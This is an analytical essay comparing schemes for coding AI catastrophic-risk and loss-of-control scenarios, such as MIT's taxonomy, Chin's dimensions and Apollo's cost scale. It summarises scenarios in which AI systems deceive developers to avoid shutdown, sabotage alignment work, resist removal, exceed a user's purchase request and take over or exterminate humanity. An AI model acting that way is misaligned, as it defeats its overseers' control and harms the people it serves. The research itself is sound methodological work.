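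The definition of intent doesn't specify whose goal counts. If an AI deceives its developers to avoid being shut down, the deception is intentional from the AI's point of view and unexpected from the developers'. For risks from AI pursuing its own goals, the most common combination is AI as the entity and intentional as the intent, at 49%, so the coders generally took the AI's point of view. TASRA's tree uses the developers' point of view throughout. Two studies could therefore follow their own rules correctly and still report opposite figures for intent from the same stories.

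Yampolskiy didn't define deployment, so Slattery and colleagues interpreted it as the point at which end users, and not just developers, use a product. This definition suits a chatbot released on a particular day better than a model that stays inside a company and does much of the company's research. Such a model might count as pre-deployment even if thousands of copies were running and it had already taken over the company's computers. Anyone coding scenarios should decide in advance whether internal use counts as deployment, because the coding of a growing number of stories depends on it.

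### One extractor and one coder

One person extracted each risk from its source, and one person coded it. They discussed difficult cases with the team, but nobody independently coded the risks a second time, so there is no kappa for entity, intent or timing. Slattery and colleagues list this as a limitation and call for tests with coders from outside the team.

The MIT AI Risk Repository does report agreement for an earlier stage, when reviewers decided which documents to include. Two reviewers who screened the same 23 articles agreed on 21 of them, and they agreed on every full text that both checked. These results don't show whether a second coder would have called a given risk intentional, which is a much harder judgment. The many changes in the first round, when three people were coding, suggest that agreement wouldn't have been perfect.

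The database also has no information on how likely or severe a risk is. A chatbot that gives a wrong answer and an AI that exterminates humanity each count as one entry. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this and present their work as a catalog, without arguing that some risks matter more than others. The omission is reasonable for a first survey of the literature, since most of the source documents contained little information on likelihood or severity. But it means a cell with 14% of the entries could represent far less danger than one with under 2%.

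Two further limits affect scenarios more directly. The researchers say that dividing risks into before and after deployment is too simple for modern AI, because companies release a model, monitor it, retrain it and release it again. They also say that the database doesn't record how risks interact, or distinguish a condition that leads to harm, such as a poorly trained AI, from the harm itself. A scenario might describe companies racing to release a powerful model, the model turning out to have dangerous abilities and goals of its own, and people losing control of their government. The database has a subdomain for each of these steps, but no way to record that one led to another.

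### The documents that never entered

Slattery and colleagues excluded documents that discussed the impacts or outcomes of AI without naming specific risks. This made sense for a study of how people classify risks, but it removes much of the most useful material for coding future scenarios. An essay about how the world might look after fifty years of AI could describe new forms of government, longer lives and the end of most paid work, and still be excluded because it doesn't present any of these as a risk.

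The definition of risk has a similar effect on individual entries. The researchers use the Society for Risk Analysis's definition, "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence", and apply it to the development or deployment of AI. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, published by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone in 2022, is in the collection and examines how AI might change science, cooperation, power, knowledge and values. Any of these could improve, but the database can record only the ways they could get worse.

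The coding also left out some bad outcomes. For example, the team considered "damage to political and economic institutions" too broad to code. The description specifies no cause, intent or time, so coders could have done little with it under this scheme. But such damage is a recognizable feature of many possible futures, and a scheme with a variable for outcomes could have kept it.

The search terms favored documents about harm. The search of academic databases returned only articles that had "risk", "harm" or "hazard" in their title, abstract or keywords, together with a term for AI and a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy". But only 21 of the 74 documents came from that search. The rest came from citations and expert recommendations, so the inclusion criteria probably mattered more than the search terms.

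One of those rules, which the team added after registering their plan for the review, excluded documents that dealt with a single category of risk. It kept the collection focused on broad taxonomies, but a detailed study of AI takeover would probably be too narrow to qualify, while a general list with one line about takeover would qualify. The Repository is therefore likely to contain many brief mentions of the most dramatic scenarios and few of the full accounts from which a coder could best determine who did what, and when.

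## Coding catastrophic risks on several dimensions at once

Short database entries can't support many variables, but a coder who works only with catastrophes can record more about each one. Two schemes from 2025 do this. Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* codes six commonly discussed risks on seven dimensions. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the AI evaluation organization Apollo Research, plots scenarios published by others on a graph of severity against persistence.

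### An early grid of AI power and agency

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) had already combined variables in this way in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. The rows of their table are eight levels of AI power, from narrow AI to an AI that spans the galaxy. The ten columns are kinds of agency, including human error, human terrorism, AI with the wrong goals, interactions among many agents, and the absence of an AI that could have prevented some other disaster. The level of power gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare, and the kind of agency shows where to aim prevention.

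The table has 80 cells, 26 of which contain an example. Turchin and Denkenberger credit the classification with identifying several neglected risks, such as bioterrorists who use narrow AI and a very advanced AI that simply halts. As in Sotala's scheme, an empty cell may only mean that nobody has supplied an example. The columns for human error, terrorism and reckless risk-taking are empty once AI reaches human level, although a terrorist could surely use a human-level AI.

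Coders also need a firmer rule for choosing a column. Turchin and Denkenberger say that most accidents have one main contributor, but they use the same crash of an Uber self-driving car to illustrate two. They first present it as a human error, because the safety driver wasn't watching the road, and later treat the car's ability to recognize pedestrians as the thing to fix. The scope is also inconsistent in places. They consider only human extinction or the end of civilization and set aside technological unemployment, but "AI-driven unemployment" fills one of the 26 cells.

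### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin uses more variables, most of which have only two levels.

| Dimension | What the coder asks | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Is the harm deliberate misuse or an accident? | Intentional, unintentional |
| Competency | Does a model succeed at something people don't want, or fail at something they do want? | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Who or what does the harm come from? | Humans, AI, a combination |
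| Polarity | Does one agent cause the harm, or do several cause it by interacting? | Single-agent, multi-agent |
| Linearity | Does the harm follow a direct causal chain, or does it involve feedback loops and cascades? | Linear, non-linear |
| Reach | Does the harm stay mostly with those involved in the activity, or spill over to third parties? | Internalized, externalized |
| Order | Is the harm a direct effect, or an unintended consequence of an earlier effect? | First-order, second-order or more |

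Linearity draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". In a complex system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures can combine into a disaster even if each part seems to work as intended. Chin's example is a highly optimized supply chain that collapses after a minor disruption.

Chin distinguishes the last three dimensions, which can look alike. A direct effect can fall on third parties, which makes it both first-order and externalized, and it can also involve feedback loops. Mass unemployment caused by automation would be a first-order effect, and political breakdown in response to it would be second-order.

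Chin chose the dimensions partly for their practical use and links each level to ways of managing the risk. For instance, intentional harms are linked to checking who the customers are, and multi-agent harms to mapping how AI systems interact. Practical use is a good reason to include a dimension, but it doesn't guarantee that the dimension will distinguish between scenarios.

Six dimensions have two levels and entity has three, so the scheme has 2⁶ × 3 = 192 cells. Chin also uses "variable" where a dimension isn't specifically relevant to a risk. Counting "variable" as an extra level of every dimension gives 3⁶ × 4 = 2,916 cells.

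The summary table codes the six risks as follows. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity | Polarity | Linearity | Reach | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Intentional | Competent | Humans | Single | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Cyber offense | Intentional | Competent | Variable | Single | Linear | Internalized | First |
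| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI | Single | Linear | Internalized | First |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Competent | Variable | Multi | Non-linear | Internalized | First |
| Environmental | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Linear | Externalized | First |
| Geopolitical | Unintentional | Variable | Variable | Variable | Non-linear | Externalized | Second |

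### How much of the scheme do six risks use?

Only CBRN has a named level on all seven dimensions, so by a strict count the six risks fill one cell out of 192.

A more generous count treats "variable" as covering every named level. Cyber offense then covers three cells, including the CBRN cell, because the attacker may be human. Sudden loss of control covers two, one of which it shares with cyber offense, so CBRN, cyber offense and sudden loss of control together cover four. Gradual loss of control adds three more, and the environmental and geopolitical risks add 12 each, for a total of 31 cells, or 16%. But 24 of the 31 come from the two risks with the most "variable" codes, so this count makes more of the scheme appear to be in use when coders choose fewer specific levels.

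No risk in the table is coded as incompetent or as a combination of humans and AI. Under Nickerson and colleagues' rule, Chin should either find examples of these two levels or delete them. Finding examples would be easy and more useful, since an AI that misreads a radar screen and starts a war would be an obvious case of incompetence.

Chin points out that each of the six risks has a distinct combination of codes, but this is partly by design, since distinctness was one of the reasons Chin chose three of them. CBRN and cyber offense differ only on entity, which is "humans" for one and "variable" for the other, so a pathogen attack and a cyberattack would get identical codes whenever a person carried out both.

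The scheme has no dimension for speed. The words "sudden" and "gradual" appear in the names of two risks but not in their codes. Chin says that AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian regime has similar dimensions to CBRN risk, although it arises very differently. The ten-year crackdown could therefore share a cell with the three-week pandemic among the six invented scenarios. Linearity can't substitute for speed, because a direct causal chain may be slow. Moreover, Kasirzadeh describes both decisive and accumulative catastrophes as non-linear, whereas Chin codes sudden loss of control as linear.

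Chin uses the flash crash of 2010 as a historical parallel for gradual loss of control, because the shift to automated trading that made the crash possible took years. The comparison makes sense only if a coder measures how long the build-up took rather than how long the harm took.

On the reach dimension, a harm is defined as internalized if it mostly affects people directly involved in the activity. Yet Chin codes both CBRN risk and a sudden loss of control that ends in human extinction as internalized. Most people killed in an engineered pandemic would have had nothing to do with making the pathogen. A coder who applied the definition literally would probably mark all six risks as externalized, so the dimension wouldn't distinguish between them.

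### Two codings of gradual loss of control

Chin codes both the competency and the order of gradual loss of control as "variable" in the running text, but as "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. No later version of the paper has appeared that resolves the difference.

The running text's coding of order is easier to defend. In Chin's example, AI displaces human workers, who then can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. This closely resembles Chin's illustration of a second-order effect, which also starts with mass unemployment. Competency is harder to code. The AI in the example is good at many tasks, which fits "competent", but the flash crash looks more like a failure.

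With the codes from the running text, gradual loss of control covers 12 cells instead of three, and the six risks together cover 40 instead of 31. Anyone who reuses the data should therefore say which version they used. One person made both sets of codes, and two of the seven codes for one risk differ between them, which is also rare evidence of how consistently a coder applies a scheme.

Chin also describes a pathway for each risk, made up of a hazard, an event and a consequence. For CBRN, a model has dangerous capabilities, someone releases a weapon, and many people die. The format fits the other risks less well. Environmental harm builds up continuously, so no single event triggers it, and in the geopolitical case Chin writes that the event could be anything. But the pathways record the order in which things happen, which the seven codes leave out. Using both to code a scenario would work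 better than using either alone.

Chin acknowledges that several risks can occur in a single story, as when a race to develop AI leads an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Such a story would need codes from several of the six rows, which describe risk categories. Chin suggests that researchers could identify new risks by exploring other combinations of the dimensions, but does not attempt this.

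### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo's researchers coded published scenarios directly, which few others have done. They reviewed 130 works from academia, think tanks and governments, and applied three filters.

They first looked for scenarios. A passage counted as one if it narrated in detail the events leading to an outcome or gave a detailed logical argument for how an AI system could bring the outcome about. The second criterion admits texts with little story, such as the philosopher Leonard Dung's five-premise argument that AI will likely lead to human extinction by 2100.

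Next, the researchers checked whether each scenario involved loss of control. Most of the works never used the term, so they accepted any scenario that could reasonably fit one of four definitions. These came from the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a bill in the US Senate, the International AI Safety Report, and the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research. The EU's definition covers humans losing the ability to reliably direct a model. Read literally, it could include a coding assistant that deletes a database against instructions. The International AI Safety Report would exclude that case because it requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Accepting a match with any of the four definitions made the filter broad, and 40 scenarios passed.

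The last filter was concreteness. A scenario passed if the researchers could estimate the economic cost of its outcome, either from a published estimate for something similar or from their own rough calculation. Only 12 passed, so this filter removed 70% of the loss-of-control scenarios.

The 12 scenarios come from eight works, two of which supply half of them. TASRA supplies three. One is the email assistant that makes people anxious, and the other two are different endings of the Production Web. Humanity perishes in the worst ending, and a shutdown leads to decades of economic hardship in the best. The unit of coding is therefore closer to an outcome than to a story, so a work that describes several possible endings can be counted several times.

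The filter also favors extinction, which accounts for four of the 12. Apollo's researchers acknowledge that extinction is unusually easy to quantify, because it's clear how many people it affects. A description of confused institutions and weakened democracies gives them much less information for an estimate.

### Severity and persistence in dollars

Severity is how many people a scenario affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI from doing more damage and stopping the process it has already set off. The researchers compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, not standing the fallen ones back up.

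They measure both by economic cost, since worse disasters tend to cost more and so do longer ones. They then convert the cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of $1 scores 0, and a cost of $550 trillion, slightly more than the estimated cost of human extinction, scores 100. The scale is logarithmic because the costs vary so widely that most of the scenarios would otherwise cluster in one corner of the graph.

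For example, the boundary of the mildest class is based on a threshold from the US Department of Homeland Security, which in 2011 counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion. The base-10 logarithm of 1.4 billion is about 9.15, and that of 550 trillion is about 14.74. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.62, so the boundary is at 62 out of 100.

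The scheme has three degrees of loss of control:

- **Deviation** covers harm below the $1.4 billion threshold that is relatively easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can eventually contain, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers the most severe and permanent outcomes, such as human extinction.

The boundary between bounded and strict has no agreed dollar value, so the researchers drew it for illustration. In its summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Apollo calls the taxonomy "approximate rather than numerically sharp", a fair description that also applies to the individual estimates. The table's costs are Apollo's central estimates, and its scores are calculated with the formula.

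| Outcome of the scenario | Estimated cost | Score | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI hacks financial systems and steals billions | $3 billion | 64 | Bounded |
| An email assistant makes people anxious | $6.32 billion | 66 | Bounded |
| AI systems running power grids cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 84 | Bounded |
| AI-directed weapons draw China and the US into conflict | $5.5 trillion | 86 | Bounded |
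| A security AI locks out the people who run critical systems | $13.3 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| An AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | 89 | Bounded |
| People shut down the Production Web, causing decades of hardship | $16.7 trillion | 90 | Bounded |
| An AI releases a highly lethal virus | $120 trillion | 96 | Bounded |
| Humanity goes extinct (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | 100 | Strict |

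Distances on this scale are easy to misread because a tenfold increase in cost always adds about seven points, whether from $1 to $10 or from $10 trillion to $100 trillion. The starting point is also arbitrary. If the scale began at $1 million instead of $1, the threshold for the mildest class would fall from 62 to 36 without any change in the scenarios.

Some of the costs depend heavily on the choice of analogy. In the security AI scenario, hospitals, ports and infrastructure "slow to a crawl", which the researchers compare with a severe hurricane. Hurricane Maria did damage worth 87% of Puerto Rico's annual GDP, and 87% of American GDP is $25.4 trillion. A similar calculation with Hurricane Sandy gives $1.28 trillion. The scenario's author supplied neither of these figures, which differ by a factor of 20. The table uses their average, $13.3 trillion.

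### One estimate on two axes

Because both axes use the same cost, all 12 scenarios lie on a diagonal line and the graph has only one independent dimension.

Apollo's researchers explain that the scenarios contain too little detail to estimate persistence separately from cost, and they consider the two roughly equivalent for these 12. Their own estimates give some reason to doubt this. In the email assistant story, people take years to notice the problem, but the estimate covers only one year of extra medical costs. The Production Web's best ending brings "decades of economic dislocation", but the researchers base its cost on the first three years of the Great Depression and call the result extremely conservative. Both estimates leave out much of the duration that cost was meant to capture as a measure of persistence.

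The word "permanent" in the definition of strict loss of control complicates the coding further, because permanence differs from persistence. The researchers define persistence as whether anyone can interrupt the harm while it is happening, whereas permanence is about whether society can recover afterwards. For example, the harm from a virus that died out within a month would be brief, but its effects would be permanent if it left too few survivors to rebuild.

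Using cost as the measure also obscures the difference between a terrible disaster and extinction. The researchers assume that the lethal virus kills between 25% and 35% of humanity, yet its score is only about four points below extinction's. A pandemic that most people survive therefore ranks almost as high as extinction on the axis labeled persistence.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) already treats severity and persistence as independent, summarizing bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence. The shared estimate can't support that reading, which also fits poorly with Apollo's description of bounded events as difficult to contain. Apollo's researchers suggest future work on scenarios in which severity and persistence diverge.

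A coder could start on that work without dollar figures by recording whether people in the scenario try to stop the AI, whether they succeed, and whether stopping it ends the harm. The security AI scenario includes most of this information, since people take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow.

### An empty mildest class

None of the 12 scenarios is a deviation, the mildest class; eight are bounded and four are strict. A note in *The Loss of Control Playbook* gives $30 billion as the lowest cost of any plotted scenario, more than 20 times the threshold, but the report's appendix lists the bank theft at $3 billion and the email assistant at $6.32 billion. The deviation class is empty on either set of figures, but the appendix figures for these two scenarios are much closer to the threshold.

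That margin depends on assumptions that aren't in the original story. For the email assistant, the researchers assume that anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults and nowhere else. That adds 2.74 million people at $2,305 each. A rise of a fifth of a percentage point would have cost about $1.3 billion and made the scenario a deviation. The original story mentions only "a large fraction of the population", which suggests a higher figure, but a coder would have to invent the exact number.

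The appendix also misstates the low estimate for the blackout scenario as $0.82 billion, which would fall below the threshold. The calculation gives $0.82 trillion, and the reported average is correct only with that figure.

Apollo's researchers infer from the empty class that "loss of control", as the literature uses it, doesn't cover events below the threshold or anything that AI has done so far. The inference is weak because they selected works about the implications of future AI progress, and people who write about that rarely invent minor incidents. Some of the 28 scenarios that they couldn't price may also have been mild. Their examples of deviation, the mildest class, are real incidents, including one in which an AI agent bought something for a user who had only asked it to find the cheapest option. The other two classes describe imagined futures, so comparing the sizes of the classes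 would reveal little about either kind.

### Futures without a price

The researchers define a scenario as loss of control only if it ends badly, so the graph would exclude a story in which humans lose control of AI and live well under it.

Disempowerment is harder to quantify, because people could lose all influence over the future without dying or even becoming poorer. The researchers leave open how to do it. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kasirzadeh's paper were both among the 130 works, but neither supplied any of the 12 scenarios.

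Two of the works that did supply one are also mainly about disempowerment. Dung defines it as any condition in which humanity is permanently unable to determine its own future, and considers extinction its most likely form. Carlsmith's report describes extinction as "one salient route" to it. Apollo's researchers coded both as human extinction, at $543.5 trillion each. Like Clarke and Martin, they attributed a more specific scenario to Carlsmith's report than the one he described. The method encouraged this mistake because it assigned a dollar value to extinction but not to other forms of disempowerment.

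## Applying a published taxonomy to new material

Some new material probably won't fit a borrowed taxonomy, as Apollo's researchers found with disempowerment. The coder can force such material into the nearest category, assign it to a residual category or extend the taxonomy.

Suppose a taxonomy's only categories are privacy violations, cyberattacks and job losses, and a text describes AI tutors so patient that children stop making friends. A coder who forces it into one of these might choose job losses because the text mentions teachers, and the totals won't show the mistake. If the coder chooses "other", readers can see that something didn't fit but not what it was. Adding a category for damage to relationships would record the harm properly but make the results harder to compare with results from the original taxonomy.

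### Forcing a fit

The MIT AI Risk Initiative uses language models to classify reports of real incidents. Its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which the models had to choose one domain and one subdomain for each incident, even if several applied. If scammers cloned a politician's voice to ask for donations, for example, a model would have to choose between fraud and political disinformation. The team suggests scoring the relevance of every category instead. That would preserve the overlap, but anyone counting incidents would still have to set a minimum score for including an incident in a category.

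A risk forced into a category that doesn't suit it can also be counted as a success. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, 26 workers each classified five risks from AI agents, 130 in all, under three taxonomies: the researchers' own, the generative AI taxonomy they had based it on, and MIT's Domain Taxonomy. The workers could answer "no good fit", but the reported success rates of 97.7%, 96.2% and 96.9% would mean they did so only three, five and four times, respectively.

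Under MIT's taxonomy, 52% of the classifications fell into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". A family doctor complained that this taxonomy emphasized the technical failure over the risk to patients. A category this broad is effectively a residual category, so a study should report the share of units in its largest category as well as the share that fit no category.

### Extending the taxonomy for workplace agents

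The workplace researchers chose the third option. A language model generated scenarios from 2,078 job tasks and matched them to the existing taxonomy, and the researchers matched the 233 real incidents and agent failures by hand. When several unmatched scenarios shared a theme, the researchers made that theme a new subcategory if it belonged under an existing category, and a new category otherwise.

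The extended taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 subcategories, compared with 12 and 48 in the original. The researchers don't report what share of scenarios went unmatched, so readers can't tell how much of the material the new categories cover. In the test with workers, participants found no good fit for about 4% of risks under the original taxonomy. This suggests the share may be small, although people choosing from a list may accept a poorer match than a researcher would.

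The number of subcategories fell from 48 to 44, although the procedure as described only adds them, so the researchers must also have merged, moved or dropped some. Anyone with data coded under the original taxonomy would need a table showing where each old subcategory went.

One new category, geopolitical and security risks, came entirely from the real cases, which made up less than 3% of the material. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios belongs to it, probably because the model started from job tasks such as diagnosing patients or reviewing a company's management.

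The extended taxonomy covers all the generated scenarios, but this is weak evidence that it is exhaustive, since the researchers built it to fit them. The workers' test is better evidence because it used scenarios the researchers had held back. On that test, the extension reduced the misfits from about five to three. The workers also found the new taxonomy slightly easier to use, rating it 5.75 out of 7 against 5.46 for the original. They preferred it in 54 comparisons and the original in 30, with 46 ties. The main benefit therefore seems to be more relevant categories, with little change in how many risks fit.

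The researchers also checked for overlap by comparing the wording and meaning of their category definitions, and found little similarity on average. But categories with different definitions can still cover the same event. An agent that recommends the wrong drug fits both "erroneous actions", which concerns what the agent does, and "physical risks", which concerns what happens to people. The share of generated scenarios coded as physical risks, 5.6%, may therefore understate how many involve injury.

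A separate variable for consequences would avoid this. Mylius (2025) added one in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* after noticing that MIT's domains describe types of risk and have no specific categories for death, financial loss or damage to property. Mylius kept the domains and added a scale that rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, based on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A researcher can then count injuries without changing the domain codes.

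### Asking experts to rate overlapping risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate the 24 subdomains of MIT's taxonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts estimated how much harm each risk would do in the next five years.

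In their supplementary material, Saeri and colleagues say they chose the taxonomy partly because its designers meant it to be mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive. They write that the experts needed clearly distinct risks. But Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and Saeri and colleagues concede elsewhere in the same report that the taxonomy "forced distinct labels" on risks that interact. Saeri and Slattery worked on both projects, so unfamiliarity with the taxonomy can't explain the contradiction.

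The MIT coders chose the most relevant subdomain for each description. This works for a coder with one description to classify, but experts in the Delphi study saw only a subdomain's name and definition and had to imagine what it might include. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Under their rule for separating the two, harm that requires a human to use AI as a weapon belongs to "weapons and cyberattacks". The definitions that the experts saw don't contain this rule, and the one for "dangerous capabilities" explicitly includes harm by malicious people.

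The two risks received almost identical ratings. Both had a mean severity of 3.49 out of 5. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance that at least one of these catastrophes happens depends on how far they overlap:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one |
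|---|---|
| Every weapons catastrophe is also a capabilities catastrophe | 21.5% |
| The two are independent | 1 − (0.785 × 0.79) = 38% |
| The two never happen together | 21.5% + 21.0% = 42.5% |

The ratings don't show which assumption is closest to what the experts believed. The two panels also differed because experts rated only the risks they knew about.

Overlap also affects the study's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If MIT had combined dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks, the result would have been 17 of 23, without any change in anyone's view of the future. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues rightly warn against combining the estimates this way, since they didn't ask about combined probabilities and the outcomes are probably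 correlated.

Each expert could choose up to three top concerns; 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, and 21.6% chose dangerous capabilities. An expert worried about AI-designed pathogens could have chosen either category or both. The share who chose at least one of the two could be anywhere from 26.8% to 48.4%, so the ranking may understate how widespread the worry is.

The taxonomy includes the welfare of AI systems, but the severity scale didn't. None of its ten kinds of harm could happen to an AI, so Saeri and colleagues told the experts to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several experts said their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing. The researchers left these ratings out of the main charts and cautioned that a low score doesn't mean the experts thought the risk unimportant. This was better than presenting the adapted ratings as ordinary results, but a separate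 scale for AI welfare would have been better still.

### From risks to events and laws

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, displays codes that a language model assigned to 988 incidents under MIT's Causal Taxonomy. The table compares these codes with those that Slattery and colleagues gave to published risks.

| Variable | Level | Published risks | Reported incidents |
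|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | AI | 42% | 71% |
| | Human | 38% | 28% |
| | Other | 20% | 1% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 42% |
| | Unintentional | 35% | 57% |
| | Other | 30% | 1% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 13% | 2% |
| | Post-deployment | 62% | 97% |
| | Other | 25% | 1% |

An incident usually enters the database after an AI system has affected somebody, so almost every incident is post-deployment. The table therefore can't show that writers on AI risk underestimate accidents or worry too much about what happens before release. "Other" may have nearly disappeared partly because a news report tends to state who did what, unlike a heading in a list of risks. Mylius's tool also gives a separate confidence rating for whether a report contains enough information, so a vague report can receive a definite code with a low rating.

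The database's page still defines all three variables by how a risk "is presented", so a coder also has to work out what they mean for an event. For timing, the page's definition is based on when the risk occurs, but the Incident Tracker's 2026 update describes the variable as the stage from which the harm stems. The two wordings give opposite codes for a hiring system that learns a bias in training and rejects qualified women after release.

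Some domains contain very few cases when the unit is an event. Five of MIT's seven domains account for 948 of the 988 incidents. The other two, human-computer interaction and socioeconomic and environmental harm, account for about 40, or 4%, although they made up about a quarter of the published risks in 2025. Power can become concentrated over twenty years without producing an incident that anyone would report. The workplace researchers make a similar point about workers gradually losing their skills, which accounts for much of a category containing 21% of their generated scenarios. They warn that such percentages describe their collection and don't estimate how often anything happens at work.

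The MIT team's mapping of laws and policies changes the unit again, this time to the document. The team uses a language model to rate how well each of about 1,000 documents, most of them American, covers each subdomain. A document can cover many subdomains, so overlap between them causes fewer problems than when a coder must choose one. For example, a law on AI and bioweapons can count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The resulting figures are the shares of documents that mention each subject, so they can add up to far more than 100%.

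The mapping also replaces the Causal Taxonomy's two named levels of timing with six stages of an AI system's life, and allows several stages per document. CSET's list of the mapping's variables doesn't include entity or intent. This makes sense because a law might apply to both deliberate and accidental harm, so a reader would learn little from a single code for intent.

The subdomain "governance failure" changed meaning when the team applied it to laws. In the risk taxonomy, it means regulation too weak or too slow to manage AI. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary of the project's pilot, lists it first among the most-covered risks. But a law can set up an oversight board for AI without discussing the risk that governance will fail. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* now warns that the model applies the category too unreliably for this result to be used.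 Another of the initiative's pages still ranks governance failure among the most-covered subdomains, with only a general caution that the model tends to overestimate coverage in documents that use governance language.

### Rules for borrowing a scheme

A researcher should first code a pilot sample that includes every kind of source in the collection, even the rare ones, and is large enough to reveal uncommon problems. If 5% of units fit the taxonomy badly in a particular way, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of containing none of them (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60), while a sample of 60 has about a 5% chance. The incident pilot used ten incidents, and the governance pilot compared models with human reviewers on only six documents. After revising the rules, the researcher should test them on new units. The incident team refined one set of instructions and judged the result on the same ten incidents,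 but plans to hold some incidents back next time.

Coders should record the share of scenarios that don't fit the taxonomy before they change it, because that share disappears once they add categories for the misfits. It helps to report the share separately for each source and each kind of misfit. If most misfits fit several categories, adding another category will probably increase the overlap, and a new variable or a clearer coding rule is more likely to help.

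Any change to a definition needs a date, a version number and a note on what happens to the old codes. The AI Incident Database's page uses a version of MIT's taxonomy with 23 subdomains, from before the team added risks from interactions between AI systems, so it shows no incidents of that kind even if some have occurred. The harm scale is also hard to follow because it has ten categories in the 2026 update and 13 in the initiative's incident timeline.

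Saeri and colleagues set a better example when they adapted the severity scale for their experts. People who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low a threshold for a catastrophic loss, so the researchers raised it to $100 billion. The level below still ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion didn't fit any level. They published both the change and the gap, so readers can allow for them.

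Researchers should not compare proportions across collections with different units. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has a tool that links its risks, incidents and laws through a shared structure, which makes such comparisons tempting, but the initiative tells users in its guidance to distinguish reported incidents from predicted risks. Researchers can more safely use one collection to look for gaps in another. A type of incident that no published scenario describes is worth investigating, whatever share of incidents it makes up. To compare frequencies, researchers would have to rewrite a sample from each collection in the same format and code both samples under the same rules. Even then, the result would show what people had chosen to report or imagine, which may differ a good deal from what is likely to happen.

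## The same four scenarios coded under each scheme

The differences between the schemes are easiest to see when a coder applies all of them to the same texts. In the example below, one coder coded four published scenarios under Clarke and Martin's three variables, the decisive–accumulative distinction, TASRA's types, MIT's Causal Taxonomy, and the seven dimensions in Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. The example is only an illustration, because kappa can't be calculated without a second coder and some of the codes would probably change on a second reading.

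### The four scenarios

In Critch and Russell's Production Web, competing software companies sell AI assistants that can manage a company's staff. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Life improves in almost every country, and companies that keep their human workers fail. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and freight trade with one another until they need nothing from outside. They pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which their software learned by imitating business leaders. Auditors can't follow what they do, and their boards can't tell whether they are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the goals are wrong, people depend on the companies too much to stop them, and farmland, drinking water and oxygen are running out. The story could end in a shutdown followed by decades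 of hardship, a war with the companies, or extinction.

In the race ending of AI 2027, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a model called Agent-4 does much of the research at a company called OpenBrain and runs its cybersecurity. Tests suggest that Agent-4 is quietly sabotaging work on AI alignment, and the safety team wants to shelve it. But the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. According to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, AI agents kill all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centers. Kokotajlo and his colleagues later moved their forecast for superintelligence to 2034, which changes the dates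 but not the order of events.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a future with no sudden jump in AI capabilities and no AI conspiracy. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today largely because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. For example, about 60% of American GDP has gone to labor for over a century. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies use their growing wealth to shape laws and public opinion, and competitors displace anyone who resists. In the milder version, people stay wealthy but lose their influence over the future. In the more severe one, they can't meet their basic needs and may die out.

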